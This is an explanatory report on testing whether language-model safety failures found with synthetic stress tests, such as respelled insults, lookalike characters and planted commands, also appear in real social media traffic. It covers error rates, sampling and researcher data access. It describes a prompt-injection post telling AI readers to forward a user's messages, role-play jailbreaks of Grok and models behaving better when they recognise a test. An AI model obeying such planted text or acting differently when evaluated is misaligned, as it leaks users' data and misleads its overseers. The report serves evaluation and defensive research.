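# Testing whether language model safety failures found on synthetic data also occur on real social media traffic

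## Stress tests, real posts and the failures they look for

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are now used on social media to label posts as harmful or acceptable, answer users in public threads, and read feeds for people who have given them a task. Researchers look for safety failures in these systems largely by testing them on text written or altered for the purpose, such as misspelled insults, hateful posts generated by the hundred, or commands planted in invented pages. These tests find failures quickly, but they do not by themselves establish whether the same failures occur on real posts, or how often.

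Perspective API, a service built by Jigsaw and Google, scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. It once gave "I think the 1 million sales is total bullshit though" a score of 0.79. An attack program changed one letter, making "bullshkt", and the score fell to 0.07, so a platform that removed everything above 0.5 would have let the comment through. The published tricks had mostly stopped working by 2022, when Ye, Le and Lee retested them for *NoisyHate* (2023). The altered sentence then scored 0.55, and the score for an altered insult, "idiiot", had risen from 0.20 to 0.88.

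Ye and colleagues took toxic comments and replaced one important word in each with a respelling from social media, such as "stuppppid" or "st*pid". At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the clean comments and 67.2% of the respelled ones. A detector built on RoBERTa, a small language model, caught the most clean comments, 91.5%, but fewer than 56% of the respelled ones. So the weakness isn't limited to typos generated by one program. But the test doesn't measure how common such comments are, because although people invented the respellings, an algorithm inserted them into the comments, and the researchers set it to favour the rarer kinds.

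### What counts as a failure in each role

A model that judges posts fails when it labels one wrongly, which may leave a threat up or take a joke down. The use of models for this work has grown fast. Meta paid contractors for years to review posts by hand, but in 2026 it began to shift the work to tools built on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A later article, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), cites Financial Times reporting that the models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

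Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well this works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems often remove acceptable posts and miss nuance, especially outside English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while performance on hard cases in smaller languages gets worse.

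When a model takes part in public conversation, the failures to look for are in what it writes, such as an insult or a false accusation against a named person. In *@GROKSET*, for example, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) counted toxic replies by Grok, the chatbot on X.

An agent reads posts as part of a larger task, such as summarising a feed or answering messages, and can act using tools. Its characteristic failure is to mistake text in a post for an instruction from its user, which researchers call prompt injection. For example, a post might tell any AI assistant reading it to forward its user's last ten messages to a certain address. A judge that checks only for hate and violence could correctly pass the post, and a chatbot replying in the thread might joke about it, but an agent that obeyed it would leak private messages. Whether a post causes a failure therefore depends on the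 job of the model that reads it, so a test in one role is weak evidence about another.

### Synthetic, real and representative

A *stress test* uses inputs chosen or built to make a model fail. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from 980 Chinese texts. They used rules to replace characters with their visible components or with lookalike symbols from other scripts, then gave the original and altered versions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the altered versions, the share of harmful items that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless items that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points.

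Changes of this sort, made by a rule or a model, are *synthetic perturbations*. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the moderation filter on the streaming site Twitch, the language model GPT-4o altered 50 offensive fragments by adding spaces and punctuation or reversing their letters. A *human-written perturbation* is a respelling or rewording that people themselves used in posts. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of such respellings, defines perturbations to include changes by both machines and people, and does not require that a change fool any model. Omitting that requirement is sensible because it separates the description of a change from its effect. *Naturally occurring text* is text that someone wrote for their own purposes, with no test in mind.

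The *trigger* is the feature of an input that researchers think causes the failure, such as an odd spelling or a hidden command. A trigger isn't always harmful. On TikTok, for example, people write "unalive" for "dead" and "leg booty" for "LGBT" (*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, 2024). A post about a funeral can contain the same kind of trigger as a death threat, so a model that learns to associate strange spellings with harm may start removing posts about funerals.

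A test set of real posts can still be unrepresentative of the platform they came from. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 comments by real users of RedNote, a Chinese social network, who had swapped words for others that sound similar. The literal meaning of one comment is that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it sounds similar to "This idiot has gone crazy". The researchers looked for this kind of wordplay, dropped comments that were unclear without their context, and kept exactly 250 offensive and 250 harmless ones. Offensive comments and disguised wording are surely less common across RedNote as a whole, so the number of errors on this set cannot be used to estimate the number on the platform.

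Synthetic text can match what people really type. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) checked whether respellings generated by programs also appear in real comments. A program called TextBugger produced 244 variants of five common English swear words, and 126 of them had each been used by at least 50 different Reddit commenters. But for a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of TextBugger's variants appeared in 34 million news comments, and for two other programs the figure was below 0.3%. These are shares of distinct spellings, regardless of how many people used each one, so they cannot be converted into a share of comments.

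Test designers can also make their tests realistic from the start. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) collected 240 toxic images that people had altered to get past moderation, identified 21 methods of alteration in them, and based its test cases on those methods.

### Two error rates on 100 posts

A *failure rate* is the share of a specified set of inputs on which a model fails. A model that judges posts has two failure rates, one for harmful posts and one for acceptable posts. Suppose 10 of 100 posts are harmful and a model sorts all 100 as follows (the numbers are invented).

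| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable posts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful posts that the model flags (7 of 10, or 70%). The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). The model labels 88 of the 100 posts correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would label 90 correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful (7 of 16, or 44%).

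There is a trade-off between the two error rates. On the RedNote comments, GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones and flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-72B missed 104 offensive comments but flagged 38 harmless ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best combined score, missed 114 and flagged 19, for a sensitivity of 54.4% and a false positive rate of 7.6%.

Precision depends on something else as well: how common harmful posts are in the set. Of o3-mini's 155 flags on the balanced set, 136 were correct, or 88%. Now apply its two rates to 10,000 comments of which 100 are offensive. It would catch about 54 of those and flag about 752 of the 9,900 harmless ones, and only some 7% of its flags would be correct. (Even this assumes that ordinary harmless comments give the model as much trouble as harmless wordplay does, which they may not.)

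In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search about 2 million chat messages from the children's gaming platform for unsafe ones that its filter had let through. They also tested the model on 2,000 blocks of conversation that they had labelled by hand. It caught 71.4% of the unsafe blocks (its sensitivity), but only 31.4% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe (its precision).

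### From a failure rate to a number of failures

A stress test yields a failure rate on posts with the trigger. To get from there to a number of failures one also needs the volume of posts and the *prevalence* of the trigger, where prevalence means the share of all traffic that has a given feature or shows a given failure:

**expected failures = number of posts × share with the trigger × failure rate on those posts**

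If a platform receives 10 million comments a day, and one in 10,000 is toxic and contains a respelled word, it receives 1,000 such comments a day. Perspective missed 32.8% of the respelled comments in *NoisyHate*, so at that rate it would miss 328 of them. If only one comment in a million fits the description, there would be 10 a day and Perspective would miss about three. The stress-test result is the same in both cases, but the number of misses depends on how common such comments are. The test did not measure that, so someone has to estimate it from a sample of real traffic.

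The last term must be the failure rate on posts with the trigger as they occur on the platform, and a test set that favours unusual respellings may put it too high or too low. The multiplied total also includes failures that the trigger didn't cause. Perspective missed 18.6% of the same comments when the spelling was normal, so about 186 of the 328 misses would have happened anyway and the respelling accounts for the other 142.

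A further quantity is *exposure*, which is how often people or AI agents encounter a trigger or a failed output. Meta measures prevalence as a share of views rather than posts because, as its methods page *Prevalence* explains, a violating post may be seen a million times or not at all. By that measure, violent and graphic content made up 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook in the latest figures in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Its share of posts could be quite different. Converting missed posts into views requires multiplying their number by their average audience, which may be larger or smaller than that of posts in general. Views alone don't measure harm. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views times the impact of each view, and conceded that the impact of each view is much harder to gauge.

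False positives are better measured by counting posts than views, because a post that a model wrongly removes soon gets no views, and the harm falls on its author. When volume is high, even a low error rate can mean many mistaken removals. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could mean up to 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion items. Meta calls this a measure of "enforcement precision", but the denominator is everything posted. Precision normally divides by the number of items removed, and by that measure Meta's result could look much worse.

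### Why researchers write their own test posts

The best reason to test on something other than real posts is control. Wang and colleagues had an original and an altered version of each text, so they could attribute a changed verdict to the altered characters. A post found on a platform has no unaltered version to compare it with. They could also choose which words to alter. When they altered only the words that made a text offensive, 77.3% of the models' correct decisions on the originals stayed correct. When they altered only the surrounding words, the figure was 81.6%.

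Real data are also hard to collect and share. Roblox offers no way to download chats, so Kaushik and colleagues recorded 336 hours of gameplay and extracted the messages from the video with text-recognition software. They judged a full manual review "prohibitively expensive", so they used a language model as a first filter. To protect privacy, they also replaced usernames, removed personal details and ran every model on their own machines so that children's conversations would not pass to an outside company. Migliarini and colleagues publish only the identification numbers of the posts in their collection, and other researchers must fetch the text from X themselves. Posts that users have since deleted are unavailable, which respects those users' wishes but makes the study harder to repeat.

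Some harms are so rare that a sample of ordinary size contains almost none. For some kinds of violation, Meta finds too few cases to estimate their prevalence and gives only an upper limit. In the Roblox chats, the model's explanations indicated self-harm in 192 of about 39,000 blocks of 50 messages, before anyone had removed false positives. A researcher with a text generator can produce that many examples in an afternoon, including kinds that no one has yet posted.

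## How to check a stress-test result against real posts

A moderation model fails more often on some kinds of posts than on others. It might miss 5% of insults that contain a well-known slur, 25% of insults with swapped letters and half of those that rely on sarcasm. Its failure rate on a platform is an average over all these kinds, weighted by their share of traffic. A stress test also produces an average, but the tester chooses the weights and often writes the posts too. Checking the test against real posts means measuring the difference between the two averages and explaining it.

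### Two averages

Number the kinds of post 1, 2, 3 and so on. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of the real posts, and the model fails on a fraction rₖ of them, its real failure rate is

**R = Σ pₖrₖ**

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds. In the test, kind k makes up a share qₖ and the model fails on a fraction tₖ, so the test result is

**T = Σ qₖtₖ**

The tester may have left some kinds out altogether. Call those kinds j. Subtracting R from T and rearranging gives

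**T − R = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)tₖ + Σ pₖ(tₖ − rₖ) − Σ pⱼrⱼ**

where k now runs only over the kinds in the test. The term with (qₖ − pₖ) is the effect of wrong shares. The term with (tₖ − rₖ) arises when test posts are harder or easier than real posts of the same kind. The term with j contains the failures on kinds that nobody tested. Anyone who knows the real shares can remove the effect of wrong shares by reweighting the old results, but the rest of the gap can be measured only by running the model on real posts.

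Testers look for posts on which they expect the model to fail, so a mix of posts in the wrong proportions usually raises the measured failure rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that many evaluations use "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". They compare how often models fail on prompts that made earlier models misbehave and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violent content in 16.9% of its replies to the selected prompts, and in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use. Much of that gap must exist because few ordinary conversations invite violent content. But selected prompts can also miss failures that occur in ordinary use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model's failure rate was 0.0% on the selected prompts and 11.4 per 100,000 replies in ordinary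 use.

Unrealistic triggers also tend to raise the measured failure rate. An attack program can try hundreds of spellings and keep the one that makes the model fail, whereas a person who respells an insult wants other people to understand it and rarely knows how the model will respond. Other differences can lower the rate. Explicit generated hate may be easier to catch than real hate that is only implied, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

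A stress test will understate the failure rate if the kinds of posts it leaves out are harder for the model than the ones it uses instead. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, collected hateful tweets without relying on a list of slurs, and found that existing detectors did far worse on them than on earlier data. Chatbot tests can have the same problem. In the Grok conversations that Migliarini and colleagues collected, users got past the safety filters by asking the model to play a character or by getting it to copy their tone. A tester who tried only elaborate technical attacks would have missed these methods.

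Differences in labeling can exaggerate the failure rate on either the stress test or the real posts. Someone who alters a hateful text usually keeps its old label, but if the alteration has made the text unreadable, a model that allows it has arguably done nothing wrong. With real posts, the problem is more often a broad definition. One of Rahman and colleagues' examples of hate speech is a tweet mocking Republicans for getting nothing done while they controlled all three branches of government. Many moderators would leave it up, and under their rules a model that allowed it would be right.

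Finally, both p and r change over time. When a platform blocks one spelling, people move to another, so a fixed test gradually understates the problem. Developers also repair failures, so old results overstate it. In 2022, for example, anyone still quoting the original attacks on Perspective would have overstated its weakness.

### An invented example

Suppose a team tests a moderation model on 1,000 hateful posts, half of them with swapped letters. The model misses 40% of the altered posts and 10% of the unaltered ones. The team then runs the same model on a large random sample of real hateful posts.

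| | Swapped letters | All other hateful posts | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Missed in the test | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of real hateful posts | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| Missed among real posts | 25% | 18% | 18.2% |

Of 10,000 real hateful posts, 300 have swapped letters, and the model misses 75 of these. It also misses 1,746 of the other 9,700. That makes 1,821 misses, or about 18% of all the posts, and posts with swapped letters account for about 4% of the misses. Even that 4% overstates the effect of swapped letters, because at the ordinary miss rate of 18% the model would have missed 54 of the 300 anyway. Training the model to read swapped letters as well as normal spelling would therefore prevent about 21 of the 1,821 misses.

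Suppose instead that the team had known only that 3% of real hateful posts have swapped letters, and had reweighted its test to match. It would have reported a miss rate of 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 10%, or 10.9%, well below the true rate. The test overstated the effect of swapped letters and understated the model's overall failures. The most likely reason is that real posts included something the test did not. For example, if a fifth of the other posts were veiled hate with no slur, and the model missed half of those and 10% of the rest, its miss rate on the other posts would be exactly 18%.

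### Carrying out the check

Before looking at any real posts, researchers should write a definition of failure that covers what counts as hateful, what score or answer from the model counts as a flag, and how to handle borderline cases. A trial run helps refine this definition. In their pilot, Rahman and colleagues noticed annotators labelling many pornographic tweets as hateful, so they rewrote the guidelines and based their analysis on the 4,999 tweets labelled afterwards. After the trial run, the definition must not change, or researchers will be tempted to adjust it until the results on real posts match the test. Williams and colleagues fixed the instructions for their grading model and registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting them weakened the case for their own method. Readers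 can see what changed because the registered figures are public.

The researcher next has to choose the population of posts. A model that screens posts before publication receives everything users submit, including what it then blocks, while an agent that reads a feed receives only the posts that passed moderation and that the ranking system shows it. The researcher therefore has to specify the platform, languages, dates and stage of moderation, and whether to count posts or views. Exclusions also narrow the population. For example, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and they say that their rates apply to the remaining traffic.

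The researcher samples from this population so that every post in it has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The chances can differ between posts, as long as the calculation later accounts for the differences. Posts found through a search or reported by users do not meet this condition, because nobody knows what chance the other posts had of being included.

Human annotators should then label the posts without seeing the model's verdicts, since knowing that the model flagged a post may incline them to agree. It also helps to mix the test posts with the real ones and hide which is which, so that annotators apply the same standard to both. They need to label posts the model passed as well as those it flagged, because reviewing only flagged posts can uncover false positives but not misses.

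Then the researcher runs the same version of the model on both sets, with the same prompt, threshold and surrounding context. This is difficult because companies update their models, and a real post may come with a thread or an image that the test posts lack. In Williams and colleagues' forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from differences between their test set-up and the live product, rather than from changes in what users were asking.

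The comparison needs a confidence interval. If the model misses 200 of 500 test posts with swapped letters (40%) and 25 of 100 real ones (25%), the difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval of 5.5 to 24.5. The test almost certainly overstated this failure, but it's unclear by how much.

The report should state the denominator of every rate, because a reader who sees a rate without one may mistake it for a different rate. In the invented example, the model misses 25% of real hateful posts with swapped letters. These misses are 0.75% of all hateful posts and, if one post in 100 is hateful, 0.0075% of all posts.

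### How many posts are enough

If a researcher checks n random posts and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n. A failure rate of p gives a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no failures. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 0.3% after 1,000 posts with no failures and 0.03% after 10,000. Researchers who report finding no failures should always include this bound.

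The rule assumes that the researcher would have recognised a failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents, describes a judge that flagged nothing in one set of data. It concludes that such a zero places no limit on the true rate unless people have independently measured what the judge misses. If they have, the bound becomes 3/(sn), where s is the judge's sensitivity. If a judge catches a fifth of failures and finds none in 1,000 posts, the researcher can rule out only rates above 1.5%.

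Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they searched for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they divided the 5% risk of error among up to ten types. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. The 3/n rule would have given a bound nearly seven times lower.

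Measuring a failure rate on a rare trigger takes far more posts. If a trigger occurs in 0.021% of traffic, a researcher who wants 30 examples needs, on average, 30 ÷ 0.00021, or about 143,000 random posts. A sample of that size has a roughly even chance of containing fewer than 30 examples, and the researcher would need about 188,000 posts to be 95% sure of getting 30. Even 30 examples give only a rough estimate. If the model missed 8 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 14% to 44%, which includes the 40% from the invented test.

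If a program can recognise the trigger, people can label only the posts it picks out instead of reading all 143,000. But the program will find only the versions of the trigger that its author thought of, so someone should also read a random sample of the posts it rejected.

### Sampling suspicious posts more heavily

When harmful posts are rare, random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort. Stratified sampling divides the posts into groups, takes more from the groups where harm is likely, and then weights each group by its true size.

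In another invented example, a lightweight classifier rates 20,000 of a million posts as suspicious and the other 980,000 as ordinary. Reviewers label 1,000 posts from each group and find 300 hateful posts among the suspicious ones and 2 among the ordinary ones. Each suspicious post in the sample represents 20 posts and each ordinary one represents 980, so the estimate is 300 × 20 + 2 × 980 = 7,960 hateful posts, or 0.8%. A random sample of 2,000 posts would have contained about 16 hateful posts instead of 302.

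Suppose the model under test misses 30 of the 300 and both of the 2. The unweighted miss rate is 32 out of 302, or about 11%, while the weighted rate is 2,560 out of 7,960, or 32%. Nearly all of the difference comes from those two posts, and the 95% interval for the number of hateful posts in the ordinary group runs from about 240 to 7,000. A gap like this is likely whenever the cheap classifier resembles the model under test, because both will miss the same kinds of posts. It is therefore worth labeling more posts from the ordinary group than its low yield suggests.

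Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company makes each item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance when computing the share of views that went to violating content. The risk score affects only which items get a label, and a small added constant gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating items as samples selected by views alone.

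Favoring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. A poor risk score widened the interval much less. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score, the interval grew by 63%, and the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%.

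### Correcting for wrong labels

At this scale the labels themselves often come from a language model, and some of them are wrong. Suppose the labelling model flags 1.0% of a random sample. Its sensitivity is 0.80, and its specificity, the share of acceptable posts that it correctly passes, is 0.995. The flags consist of real violations that it caught and acceptable posts that it flagged by mistake:

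**flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here that is 0.005 ÷ 0.795, or about 0.63%. In 100,000 posts there are about 629 violations. The labeller catches 503 of them and wrongly flags 497 acceptable posts, for a total of 1,000 flagged posts.

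The estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 1.0% at a specificity of 0.998 and zero at 0.990, since false positives alone could explain every flag. If reviewers had estimated the specificity by checking 400 acceptable posts and finding 2 wrongly flagged, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.06% to 1.8%, which is too wide for the correction to be of much use. They would have to check about 19,000 acceptable posts to estimate a false positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points.

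*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find cases of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, deals with the same difficulty. It warns that near a prevalence of one in a thousand, the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, about 78% of which were true cases. Pinterest tunes the labeller's instructions to produce few false positives, and Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

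The final interval should reflect the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, shows one way to do this. A program redraws the sample of papers 10,000 times, redraws the two error rates each time, and applies the formula to every draw. The spread of the results gives the interval. The method assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rate on the new material as on the material used to check it, which is doubtful if the checks used tidy examples and the new material contains slang. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the posts for human checking from the same daily sample.

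Wrong labels distort a model's miss rate even more than they distort prevalence. Of the 1,000 posts that the labeller flagged, only 503 are violations. If the model under test missed 18% of those violations and correctly passed 90% of the 497 acceptable posts, it would seem to miss about 54% of violations, because every acceptable post it passed would count as a miss. Having people reread the 1,000 posts would remove this error with modest effort. It wouldn't recover the 126 violations that the labeller overlooked, which are probably among the hardest.

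### Where researchers get posts in 2026

These checks require a random sample of real posts, which has become harder to get. Rahman and colleagues drew a large random sample through Twitter's programming interface (API). But Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

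The main legal route to real posts is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms with more than about 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) entitles researchers to data that is already public. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, and use it only for that purpose. The spread of illegal content is one of those risks, so a study of what moderation models miss should have a good chance of qualifying.

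Platforms have often interpreted these rules narrowly. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, €40 million of it over researchers' access. The Commission stated in its decision that applicants for public data need not be in the EU or belong to an institution, and that X must not charge them or forbid them to scrape (collect posts automatically from the website). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). The fine is still being challenged in court, and the United States has announced that it will support the challenge (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

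Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, which could include platforms' internal records of the posts they have flagged. Those records would be extremely useful for this kind of check. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a conference talk reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). One team applied on the first possible day, 28 October 2025, and was rejected on 19 February 2026. The team explains in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) that it failed on five of seven points, including proof of its members' status as researchers and of their data security.

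In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (which it classed as a search engine) to the list of platforms with these duties. Peers (2026) keeps a running summary in *Digital Services Act*. Future researchers might no longer need to record hundreds of hours of Roblox gameplay to collect chat messages, although platforms and researchers still disagree about which data counts as public.

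Bluesky posts are much easier to obtain. The platform offers an open API, whereas TikTok requires an application and X requires payment outside the cases that the Act covers (*Beyond Disinformation*, 2026). A researcher could quickly draw a proper random sample from Bluesky, but the results would describe only Bluesky, whose users may not write as people do on TikTok. Some researchers use commercial data resellers instead. Migliarini and colleagues obtained their Grok threads through twitterapi.io and then dropped threads with fewer than two turns, so their collection cannot show how Grok behaves when a request gets no reply.

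### What deletion, privacy rules and keyword searches do to a sample

Even the platforms' official research tools can miss many posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran two automated accounts, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts that the platforms displayed, then searched for them with the official tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. At the time, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the limit to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the Instagram posts, so the 50% figure is out of date.

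Deletion is a harder problem to solve. By early March 2025, within weeks of collection, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. At each check, between a third and two-fifths of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times. Both accounts sought out political content during elections, so the losses in an ordinary feed may be smaller.

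*Survivorship bias* is the error that arises when the worst items were deleted before the data were collected. It makes harmful posts look rarer than they were, but it can make a model's miss rate look higher. For example, suppose a platform's filter removes the 700 most obvious of 1,000 hateful posts before a researcher collects the rest. If the model under test would have missed 5% of those 700 and misses half of the remaining 300, its true miss rate is 18.5%, but the researcher measures 50%. For a model that reads only what is left after moderation, 50% is the correct rate, which is another reason to define the population at the start.

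The best way to capture posts that are later removed is to save them soon after they appear. But new TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to reach the research interface, and a video removed in that time never appears in it. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available, and Meta has a similar rule. Researchers who label the posts and run the model promptly should still be able to keep the counts after deleting the posts.

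Privacy rules affect which posts can be tested and what those posts contain. TikTok leaves users under 18 out of its research data. These users wrote only 0.64% of the posts that Bekavac and Mayer collected, but their share would be much higher in a study of bullying among teenagers. Replacing names with placeholders can remove what makes a post threatening. Meta requires researchers to use its research API inside a closed computing environment that limits tools and exports, which may make it impossible to send the posts to a commercial language model for testing.

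Keyword searches help find hateful posts, which are rare, but they bias the sample. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 3% of tweets are hateful, compared with 31% of one well-known data set built from keywords. The sample contains only hate that uses the expected words, which is the easiest kind to catch, so the model's miss rate looks too low. Its false positive rate may look too high, because the acceptable posts also contain those words, as when people discuss a slur or use it among friends. The people who wrote the posts can be unrepresentative too. One user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in that data set, so a model that had learned to recognise that person's style would have done very well on it.

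Rahman and colleagues tried a compromise called pooling. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older data sets, kept every tweet that any of the resulting models scored above a threshold, and labelled a random sample of those. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, and they expressed hate in more varied ways than a word list would have found. But tweets that no model scored above the threshold had no chance of selection, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence. Adding even a small random sample of these rejected tweets would have given an estimate of how much hate they contained.

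## Experiments with artificial and human-written text changes

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, made an early comparison of artificial and real errors. They tested three systems on translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. For real errors, they collected people's misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and texts by language learners. They then replaced each word in the talks with a misspelling wherever they had one, which changed between 40% and 51% of the words. For artificial errors, they scrambled the letters of each word, swapped two neighbouring letters, or replaced one letter with the one beside it on the keyboard.

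Both kinds of error sharply reduced translation quality. On French, one system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 42.5 on clean text to 17.4 with real errors and 8.3 with keyboard slips. Every word contained a keyboard slip, but fewer than half contained a real error, so the lower score doesn't show that keyboard slips are harder to read.

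Belinkov and Bisk also retrained that system on each kind of error and tested it on the others. These are its BLEU scores on French:

| Trained on | Clean text | Scrambled words | Keyboard slips | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

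Training on artificial errors almost solved the test with artificial errors but did not improve results on real ones. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. A third were phonetic misspellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. None of their methods for generating artificial errors imitated either kind.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained translation systems on text with artificial errors, including deleted and inserted letters. A system trained only on clean text scored 34.2 on clean German text, but 12.5 when 39% of the words contained real errors. Training with the artificial errors raised the second score to 23.3, recovering about half of the loss. In Czech and French, it recovered between a fifth and a third.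 Without deletions in the training text, the German score was only 15.0. Artificial errors can therefore prepare a model for real ones if the two are similar.

But the improvement disappeared on unedited Reddit posts. The score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for translation into French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for translation into English. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that misspellings are only a small part of what makes such posts unusual. Reddit users also write new words, foreign terms, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". The earlier test used real errors, but far more of them than people make. When only 2.4% of the German words contained an error, the ordinary system lost about 1.5 points, and the special training recovered 0.2.

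### Stress tests can rank models correctly and exaggerate the differences

Later models cope much better with misspellings. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared small models trained for a single pair of languages (OPUS), a translation model covering 202 languages (NLLB), a language model adapted for translation (Tower) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words and fitted a line to the decline in COMET, another automatic measure of translation quality. For English to French, they found:

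| System | Score on clean text | Estimated loss with two letters swapped in every word | Score on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 79.2 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 81.3 |

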